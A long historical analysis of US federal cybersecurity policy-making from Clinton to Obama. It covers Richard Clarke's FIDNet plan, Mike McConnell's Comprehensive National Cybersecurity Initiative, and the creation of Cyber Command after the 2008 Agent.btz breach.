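Like Minihan, Clarke thought exercises were useful. For four or five years the government had held an annual "tabletop", in which officials from a dozen or so agencies talked through a crisis. Clarke told reporters that the 1997 exercise, which dealt with a cyberattack, was valuable because it revealed jobs that two agencies claimed and jobs that nobody thought were theirs. Pace had found the same gap in the military that summer, but unlike Clarke, he could order his staff to fill it.

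Clarke also used publicity. At the 1998 briefing he said that intruders made hundreds of unauthorized attempts on American computers every day, and he conceded that nobody could tell whether they were vandals, industrial spies or scouts for a later attack. He was still giving such warnings in October 2001, when Nextgov's *Cybersecurity point man appointed* noted that for years he had cited intelligence proof of other countries training people for cyberattacks. In Government Executive's *Ex-cybersecurity czar blasts Bush's efforts* (2004) he described his talent as being able "to find emerging issues and help them emerge", which fits Kingdon's idea of a policy entrepreneur. However, he depended on other agencies to act on those issues.

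### The Federal Intrusion Detection Network

Directive 63 called for an improved system to detect and analyze attacks, with as much private participation as possible. The National Security Council staff, where Clarke worked, responded with the Federal Intrusion Detection Network, or FIDNet. Sensors at the entry points to important civilian agency networks would watch for signs of an intruder or a virus and report them to a central site, which would look for patterns and warn other agencies. An agency watching only its own network might miss an intruder who was trying to break into several at once.

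The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys supplies and services for the government, was to run the network. The GSA began work with the FBI's center and the planning office at Commerce in May 1999, according to the timeline in Nextgov's *From FIDNet to AIDC* (2000). In July, someone leaked a draft of the national plan, which included FIDNet, to the press. The New York Times reported that the FBI would use the program to monitor private systems, but officials denied it.

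The denial was hard to believe because the draft was at best ambiguous. Menke (1999), in *NSC's net monitoring plan draws swift fire*, described a 140-page document that covered traffic on both government and commercial networks. A spokesman for House Majority Leader Dick Armey said in Government Executive's *White House finds funding for security network* (1999) that, under an early draft, the government would eventually oversee private networks too. In September, the Justice Department assured Armey in writing that FIDNet would monitor only federal executive branch networks.

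James Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected to the planners' assumption that federal employees, and even citizens who visited a government website, had consented to monitoring, which might include tracking their e-mail. The FBI's role was equally contentious. A National Security Council spokesman had said that the GSA would host the system and pass intrusions and other data to the bureau. O'Harrow (1999), in *Computer Security Proposal Is Revised*, described a more direct link, in which software would automatically relay suspicious patterns to an FBI monitoring site. Under either arrangement, the FBI could receive records about people who had merely contacted an agency online.

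Republican leaders took up the cause. Armey demanded protection from "government Peeping Toms", as quoted in *White House to review net monitoring plan* (Dorobek, 1999). In a letter to Reno that December, he reminded her that unauthorized people had already obtained 900 FBI files on American citizens, and argued that the public would not simply trust her department with its online privacy (Armey, 1999).

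Dempsey had nevertheless expected the plan to go through because, he told Menke, its supporters were very committed and its opponents inside the government were afraid of seeming soft on cyberterrorism. But within days of the leak, the House Appropriations Committee voted to bar any money for FIDNet in the Justice Department's funding bill. In a report quoted by Government Executive (1999), the committee objected to using Justice Department resources for other agencies' intrusion detection and said each agency should pay from its own budget. It did not give privacy as its reason. Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center welcomed the ban but complained that Congress had done too little to examine the privacy question.

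On September 21 the administration sent Congress a revised plan. FIDNet would collect data only on government computers, create no new links to private systems and send information to the FBI only when an agency believed it had found something suspicious. Dempsey approved. The administration requested $39 million for infrastructure protection, including about $8.4 million for FIDNet. Congress turned the request down in November, and the stated objection was again about money. An appropriations spokesman said in Government Executive's *Congress refuses to fund security network* (1999) that the request had arrived after the relevant bill became law, and complained that the White House wanted to use a Justice Department fund for a government-wide program.

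The GSA kept a minimal effort going from its operating revenue. *Computer Security* (2000), a letter from the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, lists no spending commitments for FIDNet in fiscal years 1998 or 1999. In 1999 the FBI's center committed $16.1 million and the military's new task force $7.3 million.

In June 2000 the GSA asked security contractors to comment on a draft specification. They replied that the government would do better to buy commercial monitoring services, which they could provide, and the GSA dropped FIDNet in favor of a system based on such services. That October, Senate appropriators put $8 million for FIDNet and a related program into a spending bill, and hardly anyone protested. "This is too minor," a committee aide said in Government Executive's *Once-controversial computer security plan moves forward* (2000). Clinton vetoed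 the bill on October 30, by which time the GSA had already abandoned the FIDNet design.

The privacy campaign got the automatic relay to the FBI removed from FIDNet. It doesn't fully explain why the program failed, because Congress withheld the money even after a leading critic was satisfied. The budget objections may have been a cover for members who disliked the program, but they also reflected a real weakness. Clarke's colleagues could draft a plan at the White House, but they needed the GSA to run it, the FBI to receive its reports and Congress to find the money in another department's account. Minihan, by contrast, could send his own people to break into military networks when he wanted to show that they were vulnerable.

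### Special adviser for cyberspace security

By Clarke's account, Condoleezza Rice, George W. Bush's national security adviser, and her deputy, Stephen Hadley, asked him in January 2001 to suggest parts of his portfolio that he could give up. He proposed a separate White House office for cybersecurity and surprised them by offering to run it. He said he did not want to work on terrorism for an administration that he thought was not taking it seriously. Clarke told this story in 2004, when he was publicly attacking Bush's record on terrorism, so he may have embellished his motive. The early date has independent support from Nextgov, which reported that the administration had been preparing the executive order for months before it announced his appointment.

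The White House announced Clarke's new post on October 9, 2001, four weeks after the September 11 attacks. According to its *Bush Names Terrorism, Cyberspace Security Advisors* (2001), Clarke would be the president's principal adviser on cyberspace security, coordinate the protection of information systems and chair a government-wide board. He would report to Rice and to Tom Ridge, the new homeland security adviser. Ridge and Wayne Downing, a retired general, took over counterterrorism. Clarke's new title gave him no more authority over the agencies than his old one had.

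His main product was the National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace. Clarke had planned to release it at an event in Silicon Valley, but on September 18, 2002, his board issued only a draft, with 60 days for comment. Fisher (2002) reported in *Critics Rap Bush Cyber-Security Plan* that many critics already found it too watered-down to have any effect. The draft offered recommendations to home users, companies and agencies. Clarke explained in Government Executive's *Administration unveils cybersecurity plan* (2002), "The government cannot dictate, cannot mandate, cannot alone secure cyberspace."

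The final version, about 60 pages long, came out in February 2003. In *American Cyberspace*, Schneier (2003) argued that the search for consensus had removed every hard choice. His example was a set of strong warnings about wireless networks that had disappeared between drafts because of the wireless industry. Clarke's public position on regulation had always been mild, so on that issue at least he does not look like a bold reformer whom industry defeated. Clinton's 1998 directive had made regulation a last resort, and in 2002, according to MIT News, Clarke told an audience at MIT that he did not see it as the main way to secure computers.

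On January 30, 2003, Clarke e-mailed White House colleagues that Bush had signed the cybersecurity strategy and confirmed that he was resigning. Krebs (2003), in *Bush Approves Cybersecurity Strategy*, reported that Bush signed it nearly a week after the Sapphire worm, a self-spreading program, slowed web traffic and disrupted cash machines and airline flights. Clarke warned in the e-mail that a slightly different worm could have done much more harm. The strategy had already been in development for more than a year, so the worm could at most have sped up the signing. Clarke's deputy, Howard Schmidt, took over his duties at once, although eWeek's *Ex-Security Czar Richard Clarke Speaks Out* dates Clarke's formal retirement to March.

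### What Bush signed

In August 2007 Clarke told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that he had handed Bush a document on cyberspace in the Oval Office, and that he didn't think Bush had read it before signing it. The story suggests that Clarke had access to the president but no influence, though it relies on Clarke's impression, and two reports of the speech describe the document differently. Vaas (2007), in *Former National Security Boss*, describes a letter on what the nation should do to secure cyberspace and quotes Clarke as saying "I dont think he read it." CRN's *Former Cyberterrorism Czar* describes the document as the national strategy itself and quotes him as saying "I think he never read it."

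Clarke's earlier accounts do not include this detail. The 2003 e-mail, as Krebs reported it, mentions only the signature. In 2004, Clarke had every reason to use a damaging story about the president. Yet he told National Journal's Technology Daily, in an interview carried by Government Executive, that Bush had signed and issued the strategy, that it had received "the usual amount of lip service", and that nothing had then happened for most of a year. By 2007 he was promoting a novel and had been quarreling in public with the administration for three years. He may well have been right, since presidents sign many documents they have not read closely. But he was guessing at what Bush had read, and the guess adds little to his stronger complaint that nobody carried the strategy out.

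### The effect of September 11

The September 11 attacks helped advance computer security somewhat, although they did not involve a computer intrusion. Clarke received his title within a month, and Krebs dates the start of work on the strategy to shortly after the attacks. When officials presented the draft, they cited the attacks along with the Code Red and Nimda worms of 2001. Responsibility for protecting infrastructure also moved from the Justice Department to the new Department of Homeland Security.

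Much of this was under way before the attacks. Clarke had proposed his office eight months earlier, and officials were drafting the order. Computer security remained low on the president's list of priorities. On September 20, 2002, two days after Clarke's draft appeared, Bush sent Congress his National Security Strategy. The journalist Declan McCullagh (2002) pointed out that it covered agricultural aid, AIDS and literacy in poor countries but left out cybersecurity.

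In January 2003 Homeland Security had no leaders for the division that was to protect the internet. James Clapper, the first choice to run it, had withdrawn, and the favorite for a deputy's post had recently left the government. Clarke complained in 2004 that the administration had created a cybersecurity division at the department under pressure, taken a very long time to appoint a head, and then chosen someone too junior to influence other departments. He also accused it of cutting cybersecurity research, and in 2007 he added that it had done so against the advice of Bush's own science advisers. Clarke was not a neutral witness, but Krebs reported the vacancies at the time, before Clarke began his public campaign.

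The September 11 attacks, which were not cyberattacks, thus seem to have raised cybersecurity's formal rank but lowered its share of leaders' attention. Hayden gained regular access to the White House because his agency could find terrorists. Clarke had just moved from counterterrorism to cybersecurity, which his superiors now saw mainly as a branch of homeland security. His departure complicates the comparison, though. He left about seventeen months after the attacks, within the two years that Birkland allows for an event to take effect, and some of the neglect that followed may reflect the loss of cybersecurity's chief advocate.

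### What the military owes him

Very little of the military's cyber organization goes back to Clarke. Directive 63 required the Defense Department, like every other department, to protect its own systems, but the services were already choosing a home for their joint task force in the month Clinton signed it. The GAO's letter traces the task force to concerns raised by the presidential commission whose report also led to the directive. If so, the task force and Clarke's program had a common source. The commission was listed as an audience for a briefing on Eligible Receiver in June 1997, so part of its alarm may have come from the NSA's red team. Clarke's side also looked to the military for technology, since FIDNet's planners intended to build on Defense Department systems.

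The directive gave the NSA a supporting role, so the Hoover Institution essay goes too far in arguing that Clinton "walled off" the agency from protecting infrastructure when he put the new center in the Justice Department. The directive told the NSA to assess how exposed government systems were to interception, set standards and share warnings. The center, run by the FBI, was to include staff from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and in a serious foreign attack the president could place it in support of either. The FBI kept the lead at home, and the NSA's role in protecting civilian networks was still unsettled when Bush approved a presidential cyber initiative in 2008.

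None of the main decisions on computer attack needed Clarke's approval. Cohen made the first, delegating authority to the NSA, before Clarke became national coordinator, and the later ones went through the military's chain of command.

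## Mike McConnell as Director of National Intelligence, 2007–2009

Clarke left the White House in 2003 with a signed strategy and little money to carry it out. Four years later Mike McConnell persuaded the same president to order a government-wide program, and this time the program was funded. Since leaving the NSA, McConnell had run the intelligence business of Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm with many government clients. The transcript of his confirmation hearing, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Nomination of Mike McConnell to Be Director of National Intelligence* (2007), is dated February 1, so he had been in office for only a few weeks when the program began to take shape.

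Melissa Hathaway, whom McConnell put in charge of the work, gives the fullest account in *Integrating the IC's Cyber Security Mission* (Hathaway, 2024), an essay for a CIA journal. She had known him for more than ten years, and *Obama's Cybersecurity Reviewer* (Patrizio, 2009) mentions that she was also a former Booz Allen executive. Her essay describes a team effort, but she led the team and wrote seventeen years after the events.

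### From a question to a directive

By Hathaway's account, Bush received a briefing at the NSA in March 2007 on what the United States could do in foreign networks. At the end he asked what other countries could do, and what they were already doing to the United States. The answer worried him, and he told McConnell to coordinate an assessment of the problem and bring him recommendations.

In a memo signed on April 1, McConnell told 20 agencies that he was setting up a National Cyber Study Group and that each had to lend it a senior executive. The group met every week under Hathaway. Its members explained to one another what their agencies did, what the law allowed them to do and what they were good at. Every two weeks Hathaway sent an update to all the agency heads, the White House councils on national and homeland security, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the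 president's budget.

On June 30 McConnell convened a council of the intelligence chiefs and the main users of their reports. The study group told them that intruders had targeted more than 200 companies in the defense industry and planted malicious code in software libraries associated with the F-35 fighter. Intruders had also occasionally penetrated sensitive government networks, and criminals were active in the financial sector. Hathaway recalls that the agency leaders behaved as if all this were new to them. They agreed that the president should see a strategy quickly.

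The group briefed Bush and members of his cabinet on September 20. It offered options for combining offensive and defensive capabilities and for keeping agencies from interfering with one another's operations. Bush accepted the recommendations and told the OMB to find "new" money, meaning additional funds rather than funds taken from another program.

On January 8, 2008, President Bush signed *National Security Presidential Directive/NSPD-54* (2008), which established the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a set of 12 projects with deadlines mostly 45 to 270 days away. The Office of Management and Budget was to reduce the number of connections between civilian agencies and the internet. The Department of Homeland Security was to extend Einstein, its intrusion detection system, across the civilian government by the end of the year. Other projects covered counterintelligence,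 classified networks, research, training and the security of equipment the government bought. Bush also gave five department and agency heads, including the secretary of defense and McConnell, 120 days to draft a joint plan for using offensive capabilities to defend American systems.

The Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2010) gives White House staff a larger part in producing the directive than Hathaway does. It reports that the study group brainstormed and gathered information at the start, then handed its work in late 2007 to an existing White House committee, which presented the final proposal to the president. McConnell's office set up a Joint Interagency Cyber Task Force in February 2008 to monitor the projects. In Hathaway's account, the study group turned directly into the task force after the September briefing, and she leaves out the committee. The two accounts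 are compatible on most points, but hers makes the directive look more like the work of one office than it was.

### The Oval Office version

Press accounts place the turning point at a different meeting. Washingtonian's *Hacking the Bad Guys* says McConnell requested an hour with Bush and his senior national security advisers to propose an operation against insurgents in Iraq, who were using cell phones to coordinate roadside bombings. The NSA would break into their communications and send false messages to lead fighters into the path of American troops. Bush approved the operation in 15 minutes.

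McConnell used the remaining time to tell the president that others could do the same things to American banks, power grids and telephone systems. If the September 11 attackers had succeeded in a cyberattack on one American bank, he said, the effect on the economy would have been ten times greater. Bush asked Henry Paulson, his treasury secretary and a former head of Goldman Sachs, whether this was true. Paulson said his worst fear at Goldman had been a hacker tampering with the data of a major financial institution. Bush gave McConnell 30 days to develop a plan.

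emptywheel's *The Cyber-Surge* (2009), a blog post on a National Journal article about the Iraq operation, quotes a passage that dates Bush's approval to May 2007. The article relied on a former senior official who had been at the meeting. The magazine accounts overlap so closely that they may share a source.

Both the NSA briefing and the Oval Office meeting may well have happened. Bush could have asked for an assessment in March and then, in May, demanded a plan from a group that was already at work. The press version describes a single conversation, and its 30-day deadline does not fit what followed. The cabinet briefing came about four months later and the directive about eight, after what Washingtonian itself calls months of negotiations and turf wars.

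The accounts do agree on how McConnell and his colleagues made their case. They first described what the United States could do to others, then either let the president conclude that others could do the same to the United States or told him so. McConnell also invoked September 11, which everyone in the room remembered, to convey the danger of a kind of attack that no American bank had suffered.

### Estonia and the question of dates

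In late April 2007, after Estonia's government decided to move a Soviet war memorial out of the center of Tallinn, attackers flooded the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic. The Congressional Research Service's *Botnets, Cybercrime, and Cyberterrorism* reports that NATO and the United States sent computer security experts. The attack targeted a whole country in public view, which makes it a much better candidate for a focusing event than the secret intrusions of the 1990s.

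If Hathaway's dates are right, the study group was created nearly four weeks before the attacks began, so they cannot have caused it. The GAO, however, dates both Bush's order and the group's creation to May 2007. If the GAO is right, McConnell acted within weeks of the attacks, which would be consistent with the shock-driven account.

Hathaway's earlier date is more likely, although only the memo itself could confirm it. She led the group and remembers a specific signed document, while the GAO gives only a month, which may be that of the Oval Office meeting. But the GAO interviewed officials who had taken part, only two or three years afterward, and Hathaway's memory is not perfect. She calls Clay Johnson the director of the OMB, though he was a deputy director. She lists the theft of presidential candidates' policy papers among the intrusions the group described in June 2007, but Washingtonian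 dates the break-in at Barack Obama's campaign to the last months of the 2008 race. Her date for the memo, April 1, 2007, was also a Sunday, an odd day for a memo to 20 agencies.

Even if the GAO's dating is right, there is little evidence that the attacks on Estonia were the cause. Hathaway never mentions them, and in the press accounts McConnell talks about Iraq, banks and September 11. The attacks may have made officials more receptive at the June council and the September briefing, which both came later. In Birkland's terms, the attacks would then be an event that sped up an existing trend.

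Intrusions on American networks are a stronger candidate. In March 2007 General James Cartwright, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that attacks on Defense Department computers had reduced the military's capabilities, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization. An Air Force general said that China had copied 10 to 20 terabytes of data from the Pentagon's sensitive networks. On April 25 the House Committee on Homeland Security held a hearing on the subject, *Addressing the Nation's Cybersecurity Challenges* (2007). That August the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, started a commission on cybersecurity in response, it says, to a "wave of damaging attacks" on the United States.

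But this wave of intrusions had been building for years. Moonlight Maze dated from 1998, and neither it nor its successors had moved Bush to do much beyond signing Clarke's strategy. In 2007 he gained an intelligence director, Mike McConnell, who had thought about the problem for a long time and could explain it to him in person. Bush did change his mind, as the second of the five tests requires of a shock, but the available evidence suggests that a briefing persuaded him rather than the intrusions. The directive is therefore the best support so far for the champion-driven account.

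### How McConnell moved the agencies

McConnell could not give orders to most of the agencies he needed. The task force's acting director told the GAO that the intelligence director's office could monitor projects and report on them to the president but could not make another agency carry them out. Clarke had worked under a similar limit, but McConnell had advantages in staffing and money.

The 2004 law that created McConnell's post let him convene the heads of the intelligence agencies and require agencies to lend him staff. Clarke had also chaired committees and borrowed staff, so these powers alone do not explain the difference. But they did bring senior executives together every week under someone who saw the president regularly.

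The budget mattered more. Hathaway's team assembled a single request for fiscal year 2008 and another for 2009 through 2013, combining money that agencies would otherwise have sought separately. The CIA had paid for its entire cyber program out of emergency counterterrorism funds voted after September 11, and now moved it into its regular budget. The FBI got help with a shortage of cyber agents, and the NSA got help modernizing its interception systems. Because the money was new, no agency had to give up funds for another's gain, and agencies that might have resisted a cut had good reason to support the package. Some of what they received, though, was only loosely connected to defending networks.

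In the directive, Bush tried to make the arrangement permanent by requiring every department to submit an integrated cybersecurity plan with all its future budgets. He also ordered McConnell to report on progress at least quarterly. According to Hathaway, these reports identified agencies that had not spent their money as intended and recommended where to move it. McConnell could not command these agencies, but the reports let him show their failures to the president.

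Most of the program's costs remain secret, but the GAO put Homeland Security's share at $254.9 million for fiscal year 2009, about thirty times what Clarke's colleagues had requested for FIDNet. Part of the money went to Einstein 2, a project much like FIDNet that placed sensors across civilian agencies' networks to scan the contents of traffic for malicious code. A successor, Einstein 3, was also meant to block harmful traffic, with the Defense Department's help. FIDNet, which failed in 1999, had attracted a privacy campaign after someone leaked the plan. The Einstein projects had a stronger sponsor and less publicity. The public knew little about Einstein 3, and by late 2009 Homeland Security had still not released documents explaining how it would protect privacy.

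Despite the funding, it remained unclear who was in charge. Bush had ordered a National Cyber Security Center at Homeland Security to coordinate the government's other cyber centers. Its director could require them to consult but not to agree, and the center was still not fully operational in late 2009. The task force tracked more than 80 measures of progress, but these mostly showed whether agencies had delivered plans on time, and few projects had a way to measure whether networks had become safer. The OMB objected that every project had a clearly designated lead agency and that it had always intended to measure effectiveness once the projects were running.

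### Congress and secrecy

Hathaway reports that her team gave every committee in Congress the same written statement and won praise from committee leaders. Members of the coalition briefed legislators and full committees more than 150 times over two Congresses, and Congress approved nearly all the money. She calls the result the government's first integrated cyber program.

The Center for Public Integrity reported that the Senate Armed Services and Intelligence committees considered the initiative's budget misdirected. Press reports put that budget at around $17 billion. The House Intelligence Committee called the initiative the largest and most important in the 2009 budget but objected to its excessive secrecy. It authorized only a quarter of the requested money until all its members had received a full briefing on the covert actions in the plan.

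These reports can be reconciled, since committee leaders can praise a presentation and still attach conditions to the money, and members may have become more supportive as they learned more. Hathaway presents the 150 briefings as a feat of persuasion, but some were probably needed to meet the House committee's condition for releasing the funds.

The briefings took place largely out of public view. The witnesses at one Senate hearing, *NSPD-54/HSPD-23 and the Comprehensive National Cyber Security Initiative*, were Hathaway and officials from Homeland Security, the NSA and the FBI, and its agenda lists the session as closed. In *Distribution of NSPD-54/HSPD-23* (2008), sent the day after Bush signed the directive, White House staff told recipients to share it within their departments only with people who needed to know, whether or not the text was classified.

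State Department officials and staff at the new National Cyber Security Center told the GAO that secrecy hindered their work with outside organizations. The government had classified its entire supply chain security project, even though the project presumably depended on private companies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had earlier criticized FIDNet, sued for the text of the directive. In March 2010, the Obama administration publicly described the 12 projects but kept the directive secret (EPIC, *White House Publishes Outline of Cyber Security Policies*, 2010). The NSA released it in June 2014. Most of it had been unclassified all along (Aftergood, *NSA Releases NSPD-54 on Cybersecurity Policy*, 2014).

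### Did McConnell inflate the threat?

McConnell returned to his same corner office at Booz Allen in 2009, where his unit sought cybersecurity contracts. In February 2010 he told a Senate hearing, "If we went to war today in a cyberwar, we would lose." He compared the danger to the Soviet nuclear threat and predicted a catastrophe because the country would not do enough to prevent one (Lefkow, *US would lose cyberwar*, 2010). Later that year he told a conference that a crippling attack on bank records could come as soon as the next day, and that two New York banks moved as much money in a day as half the economy's annual output (AFCEA, *Once Again, a Catastrophic Homeland Attack May Loom*, 2010).

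Critics accused McConnell of exaggerating a danger that his employer was paid to reduce. The blog emptywheel linked public unease about giving the NSA a role in cyber defense to his record of promoting the use of contractors in intelligence. The New Yorker's *The Online Threat* (2010) describes a wider dispute in which military leaders saw Chinese espionage as a warning of attacks on American infrastructure, while others worried about privacy and civil liberties and preferred a civilian response, such as more use of encryption.

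McConnell's defenders can point out that he warned of such dangers as NSA director in the 1990s, before he had a financial interest in them, and repeated the warning about bank data as intelligence director. Paulson, who was not in the security business, confirmed the fear about banks. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners had also dropped a plan to disable Saddam Hussein's banking system with a virus, for fear that it would spread to banks elsewhere. McConnell gained much of his knowledge at Booz Allen, the source of his financial interest, where he studied weaknesses in bank accounting systems with officials from the New York Stock Exchange.

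McConnell was sometimes more careful than the headlines about him suggested. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Cyber Threat Looms*, he said that states able to corrupt bank data would be acting against their own interests if they did so, while terrorists who might want to do it lacked the ability. He worried that the desire and the ability would eventually be combined. His prepared testimony, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, called for an open national debate modeled on Project Solarium, the exercise Eisenhower used to settle his strategy toward the Soviet Union. This was a notable change for someone who had run a largely secret program.

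His consistency does not prove he was right, because all his jobs since 1992 had rewarded concern about network attacks. Later events are better evidence, and they are mixed. James Lewis of CSIS told the same hearing that the greatest threat came from espionage and crime, and Scott Borg, who ran a research institute on the economics of cyberattacks, stressed the theft of business information. Over the next decade the worst known losses fitted their description. Intruders took more than 22 million security clearance records from the government's personnel office, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's hacking tools. No attack destroyed an American bank's records. McConnell was right that the networks were badly exposed, but he seems to have put too much weight on the most dramatic way an enemy could exploit them.

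### The end of the task force

The program survived a change of party, partly because its managers prepared for one. The task force briefed both candidates' transition teams in 2008. When McConnell gave Obama his first secret briefing as the Democratic nominee, Obama asked what else he should be watching, and McConnell told him cybersecurity. McConnell also favored creating a military cyber command, but that decision belonged to Gates. In February 2009 Obama ordered a 60-day review of cybersecurity policy, led by Hathaway. His administration kept the 12 projects, and the White House document *The Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative* describes the administration's own plans as building on them. That December Obama gave the new post of White House cybersecurity coordinator to Howard Schmidt, who had succeeded Clarke in 2003.

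The task force's own position was less secure than that of the projects it supervised. Agencies disliked lending it their best people, who might not come back. Its leaders did not know every agency's personnel system well enough to write performance reviews or recommend raises for the staff on loan, so an ambitious officer had little reason to stay. Rosen had found the same obstacle to innovation inside the armed services. Agencies also held back details of their most valuable access to foreign networks, even from colleagues on the task force.

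In 2015 the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, disbanded the task force and replaced it with the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which was supposed to coordinate intelligence on cyber threats and support national policy. Hathaway complains that the center concentrated on getting reports into the president's daily briefing and that nobody took over the task force's work of managing and arguing for the agencies' programs. She was defending her own creation, and she wants the intelligence director to take the lead again. The cyber centers at the FBI, the NSA, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Homeland Security stayed open, and by her account each went back to working within its own remit.

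## Robert Gates, Keith Alexander and the decision to create Cyber Command, 2008–2009

While Mike McConnell was winning money to defend civilian networks, the Defense Department was deciding who should command its own networks. Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, traces the decision to a breach of the military's classified networks in October 2008. Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026) covers his retelling of the story at a San Francisco security conference in March 2026. He said a five-person team found 1,500 pieces of Russian malware on a classified system, and the breach was contained and patched within 42 hours. The following Monday, Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, called and directed him to establish a command under a four-star officer, the highest regular rank. The command would combine the NSA's intelligence authorities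 with military ones.

Michael Warner, the command's historian, puts the choice earlier. According to a history of the command's founding that he wrote before his Hoover essay, Gates said on October 2, 2008, about three weeks before the NSA's leaders learned of the breach, that the "end state" should be a sub-unified command led by a four-star officer, which the department went on to build. Warner lists several influences on the timing.

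The breach was a very direct cause of the cyber command if Gates decided to create it only after that Monday, but if he had decided by October 2, the breach can have affected only how quickly and smoothly the department created it.

| Date | Event | Distance from October 24, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2007 | Alexander's staff write a paper proposing a unified command | 16 to 18 months before |
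| February 2008 | Officials discuss a cyber command | 8 months before |
| May 2008 | Gates orders a review | 5 months before |
| October 2, 2008 | Gates names a four-star sub-unified command as the end state | 22 days before |
| October 24, 2008 | Alexander learns of malware on classified networks | |
| October 27, 2008 | Gates telephones Alexander, by Alexander's account | 3 days after |
| November 12, 2008 | Gates puts the defensive task force, JTF-GNO, under Alexander | 19 days after |
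| June 23, 2009 | Gates orders the creation of Cyber Command | 8 months after |

### Plans made before the breach

Alexander described the earliest version of the plan at a military conference in August 2012. He said his side had written a paper "in the April, May, June time frame of 2007" concluding that the military probably needed a unified command, according to Defense News (2012). He said going straight to one was too big a step, so the logical course was to set up a sub-unified command and let it grow. The military later did this.

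He recalled this five years later, when he wanted the second stage approved, and it helped his case to say that promotion had been the plan all along. But the recollection also weakens the story he usually told, in which the breach came first. People rarely invent details that undermine a story they like to tell, so the paper probably existed.

Alexander's remarks do not tie the paper to an earlier shock that would support the shock-driven account, although his three months in 2007 include the attacks on Estonia and came right after Bush's briefing at the NSA and McConnell's call for a study group. The idea was also older than the paper. Dale Meyerrose, a former assistant director of national intelligence, told Defense News that he had argued for a unified command while still in uniform. Warner recounts that in October 2003 Donald Rumsfeld approved a classified "roadmap" under which the department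 would "fight the net" as it would a weapons system. But Rumsfeld concluded that attack and defense should have separate organizations under one distant superior.

By February 2008 officials were discussing a cyber command. On 28 February Strategic Command, which oversaw both organizations, issued a secret plan for operations in cyberspace. The contents page of U.S. Strategic Command's *USSTRATCOM CONPLAN 8039-08* (2008) lists annexes on command relationships and on working with other agencies, so staff were already formally working on who should command whom. General Kevin Chilton of the Air Force had led Strategic Command since October 2007.

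McConnell's program added a deadline of May 7, when the 120 days that Bush's January directive allowed for a joint plan on offensive capabilities ran out. Gates ordered his own review that month. The deadline and the review may have been connected, but the dates alone are not proof. McConnell favored a cyber command but had no authority over how the Defense Department organized its forces.

Gates, who became secretary in December 2006, was asking about cyberattacks well before the breach, and probably before Estonia. In January 2014, while promoting *Duty*, his memoir of his years as secretary, he told an audience in Washington that when he first took the job he had asked a departmental lawyer for a memo on when a cyberattack would count as an act of war. The memo had still not arrived when he left office, he said, in remarks that FCW's *Gates* (2014) reproduces.

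In his Hoover essay, Warner writes that "modest operational successes" by the two task forces helped convince Gates in 2008 that one commander could and should run both. He does not name the successes, but they must have come before the breach if Gates had made up his mind by October 2. Both the successes and the breach may have been reasons for the change, since the successes showed that the organizations could do the work and the breach showed that they could not do it separately.

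### The discovery, October 2008

The malware was not especially sophisticated. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) identified it as a variant of a worm about three years old, which the security company Symantec had placed in its lowest risk category in 2007. It copied itself from an infected computer to any thumb drive plugged in, and from the drive to the next computer. By June 2008 it was on a NATO government's military computers, and Mikko Hypponen of the Finnish security company F-Secure named it Agent.btz because "Agent.bty" was already in use.

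The fullest account of what followed is Ellen Nakashima's Washington Post article *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (2011), which draws on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others who knew the operation. To steal anything, Agent.btz had to signal a distant computer for instructions on which files to take. A young NSA analyst noticed these signals, called beacons, coming from the network that the Defense and State departments use for secret material. The malware also infected the network that carries top secret intelligence. Both networks were supposed to be isolated from the internet, so any program on them trying to reach the outside world was cause for alarm. The analyst belonged to a team that the agency had assembled in 2006 to hunt for suspicious activity on these networks.

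The team took a few days to conclude that the breach was serious. On October 24, Richard Schaeffer, the NSA's senior official for protecting computer systems, was in a briefing with Bush, who was making his last visit to the agency as president. An aide handed Schaeffer a note. At 4:30 that afternoon he went to Alexander's office and told him they had a problem.

The NSA's leaders therefore learned of the breach on October 24. The analyst had noticed the first beacon some days earlier, most likely that same week. Nobody established when the infection began, but the breach could have affected the decision only after someone with influence over it found out. If the October 2 date is right, the discovery could have prompted Gates's statement only if "a few days" meant more than three weeks.

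That evening NSA officials told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the deputy secretary of defense and congressional leaders. Nakashima does not list Gates among them, but he heard directly from the chairman, Admiral Michael Mullen, who also briefed Bush, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked*. Bush's briefing came about a month after the note arrived, even though he had been in the building that day.

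### Operation Buckshot Yankee

The NSA team worked through the night on a way to answer the malware's beacons with an instruction to shut itself down. On Saturday they loaded a server into a truck and drove it to a nearby DISA office to check that the fix would not disturb the programs commanders relied on. They switched it on at 2:30 p.m., and the malware on the test server went dormant. Alexander's figure of 42 hours fits this timeline if counted from Friday afternoon, which would put the end on Sunday morning.

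But the 42 hours can only cover devising and releasing the remedy. The clean-up, code-named Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months by Shachtman's count. Technicians had to find each infected computer, take it offline and reformat its hard drive. The defensive task force, JTF-GNO, did most of this work. In a history it compiled when it closed in 2010, the task force claims to have coordinated 64 commands, services and agencies, and calls the malware a "wake-up call for the Department". Lieutenant General Carroll Pollett, the new director of DISA, took over the task force in November 2008, weeks into the clean-up.

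Strategic Command raised the military's alert level for its networks. In November an order banned thumb drives throughout the department until February 2010. The ban was the operation's most controversial measure. Officers in Iraq and Afghanistan wore the drives on lanyards and used them to carry combat images and reports between units. Investigators collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, but never found the one that had started the outbreak. The most likely explanation was that someone in Afghanistan, where infections were most numerous, had used a drive at an internet café and then plugged it into a classified machine.

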